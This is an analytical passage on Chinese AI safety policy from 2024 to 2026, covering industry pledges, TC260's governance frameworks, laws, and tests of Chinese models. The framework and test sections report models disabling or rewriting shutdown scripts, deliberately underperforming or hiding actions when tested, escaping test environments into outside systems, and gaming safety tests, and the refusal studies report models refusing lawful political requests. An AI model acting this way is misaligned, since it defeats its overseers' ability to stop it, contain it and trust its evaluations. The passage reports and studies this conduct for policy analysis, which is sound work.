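On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the body that had helped the CAC with recommendation algorithms in 2019. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises the contents, which overlap a good deal with the Seoul commitments:

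| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | The British and South Korean governments | A Chinese industry alliance |
| Managing risk | Throughout a model's life | Throughout development |
| Testing | Internal and external attempts to break safeguards, among other evaluations | The same kind of testing, plus dedicated safety teams |
| Danger thresholds | Set them, and stop if a model would exceed them | Much less emphasis |
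| Openness | Publish a safety framework | More transparency and outside oversight |
| Research | Societal risks of frontier AI | Frontier AI safety, especially agents and robots |
| First deadline | The French summit in February 2025 | 15 March 2025, for details of safety teams and test data |

AI Frontiers writes that the Chinese pledge closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. Concordia AI also sees similarities, but points out that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on thresholds. This is a large difference, because the promise to stop at a threshold gives the Seoul text most of its force. A company could otherwise run a safety team, test its models and publish the results without deciding what result would make it hold a model back.

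The resemblance was partly deliberate, at least in the organisers' follow-up. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an industry ministry think tank that works closely with the alliance, asked companies to report their progress. It encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk, and referred to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. By early 2025 three Chinese companies had also signed the Seoul commitments.

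Companies renewed the pledge in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the name of the new China AI Safety and Development Association. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, by then the Chinese developer best known abroad, did not sign it.

### Was vocabulary an obstacle?

The best direct evidence that words mattered comes from the US-China talks in Geneva. Beforehand, an American official told reporters, "We're focused on how both sides define risk and safety here," as quoted in GigaLaw's *U.S., China to Discuss AI Risks Over High-Level Talks in Geneva*. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) likewise reported that the two powers had yet to agree on what safe use meant. The double meaning of *anquan* probably made agreement harder. In August 2024 a Tsinghua research centre and the Brookings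 Institution, an American think tank, published a joint glossary of AI terms.

This evidence shows that definitions took work, but not that they prevented an agreement. If the term "frontier AI" had been the obstacle, China should have avoided the texts that used it. Its record does not follow that pattern:

| Text | Main subject | Was China at the meeting? | Did China join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Frontier AI, within a wider text on AI | Yes | Yes |
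| Bletchley statement on testing | The next generation of AI models | No | No |
| American-led UN resolution | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | AI safety, innovation and inclusivity | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Severe risks of frontier AI, innovation and inclusivity | Yes | No |
| Chinese-led UN resolution | AI capacity-building | Yes | Yes |

Vocabulary could explain China's absence only in the case of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and that statement's new tasks for governments explain it at least as well. Chinese officials also did not treat the summits as alien afterwards. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says in a talk, *AI Policy in China*, that the official study materials on this decision, whose editors included Xi, referred favourably to the safety summits,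 the EU's AI legislation and some American safety standards.

Export controls are a better-supported explanation. China objected to them in the Initiative and again in Geneva, and the United States refused to discuss changing them. They also made cooperation on safety harder. In March 2025 the American government put BAAI, whose researchers had taken part in the Venice dialogue, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers notes that the list doesn't forbid non-commercial contact but is sure to discourage it. But the controls were in force throughout 2023 and 2024, and China still signed the Bletchley Declaration and co-sponsored the American resolution. The controls limited how far talks could go more than they prevented talks from happening. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly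 wrote after Geneva that nobody can fully separate a dialogue on AI from the rest of US-China relations.

The dispute over who should set the rules is the explanation that best fits the table. China joined all three texts that were either general or came from the UN, and it was not in the room for two of the three it did not join. It had complained about "exclusive groups" before Bletchley, where the hosts kept it out of the second day. The explanation is incomplete, though, because China was in the room when ministers discussed the Seoul statement, which it did not join.

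The choice of ministries probably mattered too, though there is less evidence for it. The science ministry, which had not led any of the binding AI rules, represented China at Bletchley. In Geneva, the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania co-chaired the talks. The CAC was one of six Chinese bodies present, along with the planning, science and industry ministries and the Party's foreign affairs office. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which houses the American AI safety institute and the office that administers export controls. The Chinese officials who knew most about testing models were therefore in a delegation led by diplomats, for whom AI was one item in the relationship with Washington.

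## September 2024 to 2026: catastrophic risk enters Chinese documents

In May 2024 TC260 dropped its one sentence on deception, self-replication and weapons from the draft security standard. It returned to most of these dangers on 9 September in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a general account of AI's risks and what companies, governments and users could do about them. The committee wrote the framework to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice and to build consensus among governments, companies, researchers and individuals. New versions followed on 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026, both during China's annual Cybersecurity Week.

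### What the three versions cover

In all three versions, TC260 addresses AI in general, not only generative AI services, large models or frontier models. It gives advice on research and development as well as on services, so all three versions also cover unreleased laboratory models, which the Interim Measures leave out.

| | 1.0, September 2024 | 2.0, September 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
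| Object | AI in general | AI in general, with more on open-source models | AI in general, with separate headings for agents and robots |
| Loss of control | A possible future risk, listed under ethics | A governing principle, and the first item in an appendix on trustworthy AI | A governing principle, a present defect of models and a longer-term risk |
| Misuse and attacks | Help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; automated cyberattacks | More detail on how weapons knowledge could spread | A separate heading for cyberattacks, including attacks that no human ordered |
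| Advice to developers | General | Specific measures for each stage of a system's life | Separate guidance for research and development, and an appendix on agents |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the second version kept the structure of the first and mainly added detail, with finer classes of risk and principles for grading them. The third version has more new material because the technology had changed. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes progress in long-range planning, memory and complex reasoning by *jichu da moxing* (基础大模型), "foundation large models", a term that combines two that Chinese documents had used separately. The preface also describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "executing tasks".

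This move fits poorly with rules that define AI by its output. The Interim Measures deal with content, and a regulator can read a chatbot's answer and decide whether it is acceptable. An agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools. It can delete a company's files or break into a server without publishing any content. TC260 groups the risks of agents into misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. It also added a nine-page appendix to the Chinese text, titled "Agentic AI risk management framework" in the English version. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, has translated official policy opinions from 2026 that likewise define agents by what they can do on their own (perceive, remember, decide, interact and act). The opinions still call agents a form of AI "products and services".

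Framework 3.0 contains its own English version. The headings in that version translate *yansheng* (衍生), the Chinese word for the third class of risks, as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in the next.

### Loss of control

In 2024 TC260 listed loss of control among the ethical risks of AI. It said AI might one day obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans.

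Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website and said the main aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the accompanying measures, under which humans should keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system and developers should provide "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

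The 2026 text treats some of the problem as already present. Under the ordinary defects of models, next to invented facts and weak safeguards, TC260 lists behaviour that departs from what developers expect. A model pursuing a goal may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, bypass its safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" then gives examples from industry reports:

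- Some models that received an order to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
- Some models that noticed they were being tested deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some models trying to raise their test scores used flaws in the test environment to escape it and break into real outside systems.

TC260 doesn't name the models or the companies that reported these cases, but the examples describe behaviour that a regulator might reasonably ask to have tested. An assessor can order a model to stop and see whether it does, whereas nobody can test for self-awareness. TC260 also concludes that such behaviour raises new problems for controlling and interrupting AI systems and for trusting safety evaluations.

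The preface goes further and describes a self-accelerating trend in which AI models recursively improve themselves. It says people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed human foresight and control. The chapter on principles uses the phrase "catastrophic risks" (*zainanxing fengxian*, 灾难性风险) and calls for active research on common norms for dealing with such risks.

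The wording is still cautious. Researching norms is far from adopting one, and the sentence that mentions catastrophic risks also makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". The principles call for regulators to take timely measures against risks to national security and human survival, but don't specify which measures or which regulators must take them.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that version 1.0 of the framework already listed helping malicious actors acquire knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons as an application risk. Sheehan and Singer quote a warning in version 2.0 about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Version 2.0 explained that extremists might obtain that knowledge through AI systems that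 retrieve documents while composing an answer. "Loss of control" here means the state losing control of knowledge, not operators losing control of an AI system, so a search for the phrase in Chinese documents will find more than one kind of risk.

One remedy in version 2.0 is to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data. Sheehan and Singer think the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI system inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The remedy also suits a frontier policy because it applies when developers choose their data, long before anyone sees a finished service.

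TC260 covered open-source models in less depth. It warned in 2025 that flaws in an open model would spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could use one to train a "malicious model". The only countermeasure it proposed was to assess such flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The 2026 text compares open and closed models more carefully, noting that outsiders can't easily check a closed model's safeguards, while anyone may be able to remove an open model's and the developer can't repair every copy. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce "tiered governance" (*fenji guanli*, 分级管理) for models whose parameters anyone can download.

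Cyberattacks receive much more attention in version 3.0. TC260 names three risks: people with little skill can launch complex attacks by describing what they want in ordinary language, defences based on fixed rules may no longer work, and an agent may decide on its own to attack another system to complete a legitimate task. In the third case there is no malicious user to identify, so the usual distinction between misuse and loss of control no longer applies. A second box refers to research and tests in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks, broke the limits of their test environment and connected to outside networks.

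### From guidance to standards

The frameworks don't impose duties on anyone. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television report on version 3.0, the law scholar Wen Yuheng called it a guide, not a compulsory law. But he also said regulators can measure companies against it, and he thought firms that followed it would earn their customers' trust. Press reports sometimes overstate its authority. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) names "the Chinese government" as the issuer, but the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names TC260. The drafters did work under the CAC's guidance, and one of the two institutions the notice names is the CAC's own data and technology centre.

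The advice to developers has become more specific. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual with over 30 measures. These include a way to restore earlier versions of a model during development, checks on third-party tools before deployment, and logs during operation. Version 3.0 keeps separate guidance for development, deployment, operation and use.

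In the first version, TC260 came close to proposing a frontier rule. It suggested registering AI systems whose computing power and reasoning ability reached a certain threshold, along with systems used in particular industries. It gave no figure for the threshold, but the proposal shows that Chinese standards experts were considering one based on computing power and ability in 2024. The Interim Measures, issued a year earlier, had no such threshold.

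Version 2.0 introduced a method for grading risk by three factors: how intelligent the system is, what it is used for, and how widely people use it. The 2026 principles keep all three. The first factor measures capability and is the nearest thing in TC260's current framework to the Western idea of frontier AI. The other two depend on deployment. A very capable model that only a few researchers use, for no particular application, would score low on the third factor and might score low on the second, so its grade would depend heavily on how assessors combined the factors.

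Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States would with comparable guidance. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and standards on labelling AI content were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. Labelling was an easy first case, though, because the CAC already had binding rules on it, while a standard on loss of control would have no comparable rule to support.

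Sheehan and Singer think the framework is meant more for a domestic audience than for diplomacy, although TC260 publishes it in English and presents it as a contribution to international consensus. The timing of version 2.0 fits their view. TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly met, and China presented a different AI initiative at the Assembly.

### The association and the Shanghai laboratory

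In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. It was China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but it was a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. Its main function was to give foreign institutes a Chinese organization to talk to. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot require a company to hand over a model for testing.

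By September 2025 Geopolitechs expected a new international AI organisation proposed by China to replace the association as the country's main body for AI safety governance. The international platform named in Framework 3.0's principles is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is consistent with that prediction. An organisation that has to represent many countries may be less suited to technical work on dangerous abilities than a network of laboratories.

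The Chinese document that most resembles a Western frontier safety policy is the risk framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It uses two kinds of line to sort a model's risks. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, links these lines to the laboratory's "AI-45° Law", the principle that capability and safety should rise together, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph.

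Under the framework, a yellow line is an early warning. If a model's test results stay below it, developers can deploy the model with routine monitoring. If the model crosses it, they should strengthen its safeguards and restrict its use. A red line marks an unacceptable danger, and developers should stop developing and deploying a model that crosses one. The framework applies these lines to frontier risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication.

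A red line is a result that would make a developer stop, a feature that the Chinese companies' pledge of December 2024 played down. A model that crossed a red line for biological weapons could not compensate with good behaviour elsewhere, as a model can under the average pass rate in GB/T 45654-2025. But the laboratory's framework is voluntary, and no Chinese law requires the laboratory to keep its red lines or other developers to adopt them.

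### September 2026

Officials paid unusually concentrated attention to these risks in the first half of September 2026. Concordia AI's 10 September newsletter led with the news that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. Framework 3.0 came out four days later. The CAC built its AI rules around content, so its warning is more significant than one from a laboratory or a standards committee.

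Between the two, on 13 September, the CAC's own journal published an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's civilian intelligence service. He listed six risks. According to a summary on the Chinese finance site JRJ, they were, in his order:

1. Political security, which hostile forces threaten by using deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up division.
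2. Cyberattacks, as AI makes it cheaper to find and exploit flaws in critical systems.
3. Espionage and leaks, including sensitive data that Chinese users enter into foreign AI products.
4. Unbalanced development, caused by countries that restrict other countries' access to technology.
5. Disruption of social governance, through opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility.
6. Changes in warfare, with the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as his example.

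Cyberattack is the only one of the usual catastrophic risks among the six, which leave out loss of control over AI and biological misuse. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen was reasoning about the abilities of particular advanced models, much as frontier policy requires, though his concern was danger from foreign models and foreign states.

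Lee summarises Chen's political and technical remedies as stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology, none of which involves slowing AI development.

His order of risks is easy to overinterpret. The Ministry of State Security exists to protect the political system, so its minister could be expected to put political risks first, and he does not write the AI rules. But the CAC published the essay in the same week as its committee's much longer treatment of loss of control, so it evidently saw no contradiction between them.

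### Did binding law change its object?

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first of the later changes to put AI into a national statute. Its new Article 20, quoted by the law scholar Zou Xuegeng in *Guangming Daily*, commits the state to support research on AI theory and algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision, and promote AI's use and healthy development. Zou sees Article 20 as turning experience from separate regulations, including the Interim Measures, into law.

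The article gives future rules on AI risk a firmer legal basis. But it sets tasks for the state, creates no new duties for developers, and doesn't distinguish powerful models from weak ones. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for network operators to 10 million yuan, with up to 1 million yuan for the individuals directly responsible. Those maximums apply when an operator neglects its cybersecurity duties with especially serious consequences, and training a dangerous model doesn't in itself count as neglecting those duties.

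Later legal texts mostly define what they regulate by service or use. The CAC's draft on human-like companion services, published in December 2025, covers products that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. It sets thresholds by number of users, and would require a security assessment when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The draft addresses dependence and emotional harm, which small models can cause as well as large ones. It would require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

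The courts have kept the same category. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes. Zou Xuegeng explains that under the opinion, liability generally depends on fault. A "generative AI service provider" whose system produces defamatory content becomes liable if the victim notifies it and it fails to act in time. This partly provides the conditional protection from liability that Zou and Zhang had asked for. The court also tells judges to consider how autonomous a system is. This could matter in cases about agents, but only after harm has occurred.

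China's trial measures for ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, are one binding rule that does cover research. They require a second review by outside experts for certain kinds of research, including the development of algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness, and of highly autonomous decision systems for uses that carry risks to safety or health. The CAC's public-opinion test therefore appears even in a rule on research. The list has no threshold for model size or training compute.

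Legal scholars have been more willing to use such thresholds. A draft AI law of March 2024, written by a group that included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, proposed special supervision of "critical AI", including foundation models that reached a certain level of computing power, parameters or scale of use. This is much closer to the EU's approach than anything the CAC has issued. Further expert drafts were in circulation by mid-October 2026, according to Concordia AI. None of these drafts is law, and Geopolitechs thought in 2025 that much of the academic debate had little influence on policy.

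In practice, a capability threshold is most likely to appear in export controls. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported that, from June 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led closed talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks had not yet produced a decision, and the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials would need some way of ranking models by capability to apply that last option.

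New controls followed in the autumn. Concordia AI concluded on 29 October that they did not mean the end of open-weight models, so the government does not seem to have chosen a general ban on releasing them abroad. This conclusion doesn't show whether the controls rank models by capability. Even if they do, a capability threshold in export law serves a different purpose from the one Anderljung and colleagues proposed, because it keeps valuable technology from foreigners but doesn't address the dangers a model could pose within China.

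| Text | What the line depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures, 2023 | Influence on opinion; autonomy in risky uses | Binding |
| Scholars' draft AI law, 2024 | Use, effect on people's rights, or a foundation model's compute, parameters or scale of use | Proposal |
| Companion-service draft, 2025 | Imitation of a personality; number of users | Draft when published |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, 2026 | No line within AI | Binding, but sets tasks for the state |
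| Supreme People's Court opinion, 2026 | Generative AI service; fault | Guides the courts |

### Two readings of the evidence

The case for convergence is that Chinese official documents now cover all the main dangers that Anderljung and colleagues listed in 2023: help with biological and chemical weapons, major cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also quotes Party leader Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference that July, in which he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Framework 3.0's principle on loss of control repeats that list almost item for item, so the drafters were working from Xi's priorities as well as from foreign research.

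The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. Companies have started to act too. In September and October, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, limits on cyber offence in the Kimi models and a new safety department at ByteDance.

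Some of these sources have a stake in how China's position is seen. MIRI, an American nonprofit, wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI, and its memo collects statements that make China look like a willing partner. Concordia AI promotes cooperation on AI safety and helped write the Shanghai framework. The statements and documents are public, but a collection of encouraging passages can't show how much weight officials give them.

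Lee, who works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technological competition with China, makes the best case that control of information still comes first. She describes the main Chinese debate as between control and speed. The CAC and the security ministry want to preserve the Party's command over information, data and social order. The planning and industry ministries want people and companies to adopt AI quickly, with adoption targets for new devices and agents of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. In her account, some people in China are concerned with frontier risk, but they appear to have far less institutional authority than either group.

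Her strongest point is that a Chinese developer that breaks the rules on political content can lose its business now, while one that ignores a future capability threshold faces no comparable penalty. Official priorities in late 2025 also support her. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control from artificial general intelligence as a risk but gave it medium-to-low priority, because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The government's arms control white paper mentioned AI in connection with dual-use chemicals, but not with other weapons or cyber misuse. Both came out well before Framework 3.0, and the think tank might rank the risk differently now.

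Most of the evidence for the convergence reading comes from what officials and experts have written about risk, while most of the evidence for the content-control reading comes from what companies have to do. The writings are better evidence of whether Chinese officials understand frontier risk. The requirements are more useful for predicting what a Chinese company will test before its next release.

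The Party may also be able to take loss of control seriously without giving up content control. Sheehan and Singer write that an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. A government that wants to control information has its own reasons to worry about software that deceives inspectors and ignores orders to stop. Lee asks whose control Xi means by "human control", and the Chinese documents rarely distinguish between the user's, the company's and the state's.

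## 2024 to 2026: what tests of Chinese models show

A chatbot must pass tests on political content before a Chinese developer can release it to the public, but no required test measures whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks or escape human control. If developers focus on what the rules require, their models are likely to be strict about politics and less careful about dangerous uses. Researchers have measured both, but mostly in separate studies of different models, so the results are hard to compare.

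### Political refusals

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four were Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The other five, included for comparison, were three OpenAI models and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Pan and Xu asked the questions in Chinese, and also in English for every model except Ernie Bot.

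The questions covered events that the government had censored on social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, before the CAC published the Interim Measures. They normally asked each model every question 100 times. They counted a short answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know".

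In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

The Chinese models also gave some false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu classed an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key parts of the correct one. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the OpenAI models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within that range at about 8%. The accuracy measure matched human judgements only 83% of the time, while the refusal measure matched them more than 90% of the time.

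Most of those models are now very old. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested newer ones, including four from China (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four from the United States (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). They wrote 72 political requests in English, all for help with something lawful and peaceful. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional country, for 216 prompts in all. Only the place names and the name of the government differed between versions.

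| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Refused when set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. It declined the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

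The Chinese models also refused requests for help mobilising other people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion (60% against 33%). This was true even when the requests supported the government (54% against 24%). For similar requests with no political content, the difference was only 8 percentage points.

### Law or training data?

Censorship can affect a model in two ways. A company may train the model to refuse certain questions, or put a filter in front of it, so that the service passes the filing tests. The model may also learn from already censored text, because decades of deletions have removed much of the record of protests and dissidents from the Chinese internet. Only the company's measures could be a direct effect of the AI rules.

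Pan and Xu tried to separate the two. They reasoned that if training text were the whole explanation, questions in Chinese should draw far more refusals than the same questions in English. Chinese questions did draw more refusals, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. A weakness of this argument is that a model can carry what it learned in one language over to another, so asking in English doesn't remove the influence of Chinese text.

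The other main check used 30 less sensitive questions, on which the Chinese and American models differed much less. This makes it unlikely that the Chinese models refused simply because their technology was worse. It is weaker evidence against training data as the cause, since censored text would have gaps on the same sensitive topics.

Pan and Xu also noticed that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their sample that predated August 2023, refused least. They treat this only as a hint, because ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain it, and they state that their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship.

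Liu and colleagues can rule out general caution, because the same model treated the same request differently depending on the country. They can't tell whether the difference came from training data or from the company's later adjustments. An inability to tell criticism from mobilisation is unlikely to explain why the models refused so broadly. When asked to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four Chinese models always complied, and those three correctly labelled 95% of purely critical requests as not mobilising anyone. Yet the Chinese models refused to help with 42% of such requests. One possible reason is that companies fear punishment for a wrong answer and so make their models refuse too much.

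The preference for refusing mobilisation closely resembles the CAC's legal test of "social mobilization capacity". But Chinese censors had the same priority on social media long before the AI rules, so the resemblance doesn't show that the rules caused the preference.

In the Chinese-language version of the experiment, the difference between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to about 20. The models also became more evasive, neither helping nor openly refusing in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. TC260's standard caps refusals on a bank of ordinary questions, including political ones, so companies have a reason to prefer evasive answers to refusals. Liu and colleagues did not test whether this explains the evasion.

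Foreign models provide the best evidence that training data matters by itself. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models to the public in mainland China, so the filing tests can't explain the difference. The American models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues were also more reluctant when a request concerned China.

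The language in which a model refuses most often is an unreliable guide to regulation. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that models from Chinese companies refused more often when the figure was Chinese. But DeepSeek and Qwen had their highest refusal rates in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese.

The law probably explains many of the outright refusals, and training data more of the slant in the answers models do give. Comparing the same open-weight model before and after its developer tuned it for release would help test this. Censored training text would affect both versions, whereas refusals taught during tuning would appear only in the tuned version.

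### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the first in China to track catastrophic risk across companies. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It dealt with cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score. The capability score comes from tests of skills that could serve a harmful purpose, such as exploiting software flaws or correcting a faulty laboratory procedure. The safety score comes from tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, maintains its safeguards under attack and answers honestly. Greater capability raises the risk index and greater safety lowers it, so a model's index can rise even if its safeguards have not weakened.

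Over the year before the first report, the highest index that any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The results did not divide neatly by country:

- The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas.
- DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early peaks in cyber, biological and chemical risk, and then declined.
- Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk.
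- Grok, from the American company xAI, rose sharply in loss-of-control risk.

Safeguards for biology were poor across the industry. Only 40% of the models refused more than four-fifths of the questions in one set of harmful biological questions, and 35% refused fewer than half.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from the new version's methods, so comparing the new results directly with the 2025 percentages would be risky.

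The most detailed test of a single Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails. It compared the results with those of the April version and three competitors: Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

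| Risk | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests, and may make some knowledge with harmful uses easier to acquire |
| Chemistry | Knows a great deal, but less than the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Avoids harmful persuasion more often than its predecessor did, but clearly less often than the competitors |
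| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy or improve itself or to act covertly for long |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models. Its safeguards were a bigger concern. Under deliberate attack, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and adding guardrails restored 18 to 47 points. In 40% of the relevant cases, the model without guardrails rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off. Guardrails reduced that to 12%.

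These results point to a limit of rules that apply to services. DeepSeek can run guardrails on its own service, where Chinese officials can also inspect them. But anyone who downloads the model can run it without external guardrails, so a model that is reasonably safe as a filed service can be much less safe on someone else's computer.

The shutdown figures may be higher or lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months.

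### The American assessments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, has evaluated several Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested the first version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI combined the results of a set of benchmarks into one measure of capability and found that the model was about eight months behind the leading models. This figure does not measure the model's safeguards. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has since announced that CAISI also assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June.

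CAISI also measures political alignment with a "CCP alignment score". It asks a model a fixed set of questions and calculates the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agree with. CAISI (2025) expanded the set of questions for an evaluation that December, and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with those in its earlier report on DeepSeek. That report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, named security weaknesses and censorship as the main dangers for developers and consumers.

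*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a June report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is much more alarming. It covers seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Remler sorts the risks to the United States into three groups (military and biological, informational, and economic) and asks what Chinese systems can already do, whether or not American ones do it better. He does not calculate an overall score.

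By this standard, he concludes that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. He also reports that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. The ratio doesn't show how often this happened. For example, the rates could have been 12% for DeepSeek-based agents and 1% for American ones, or 60% and 5%.

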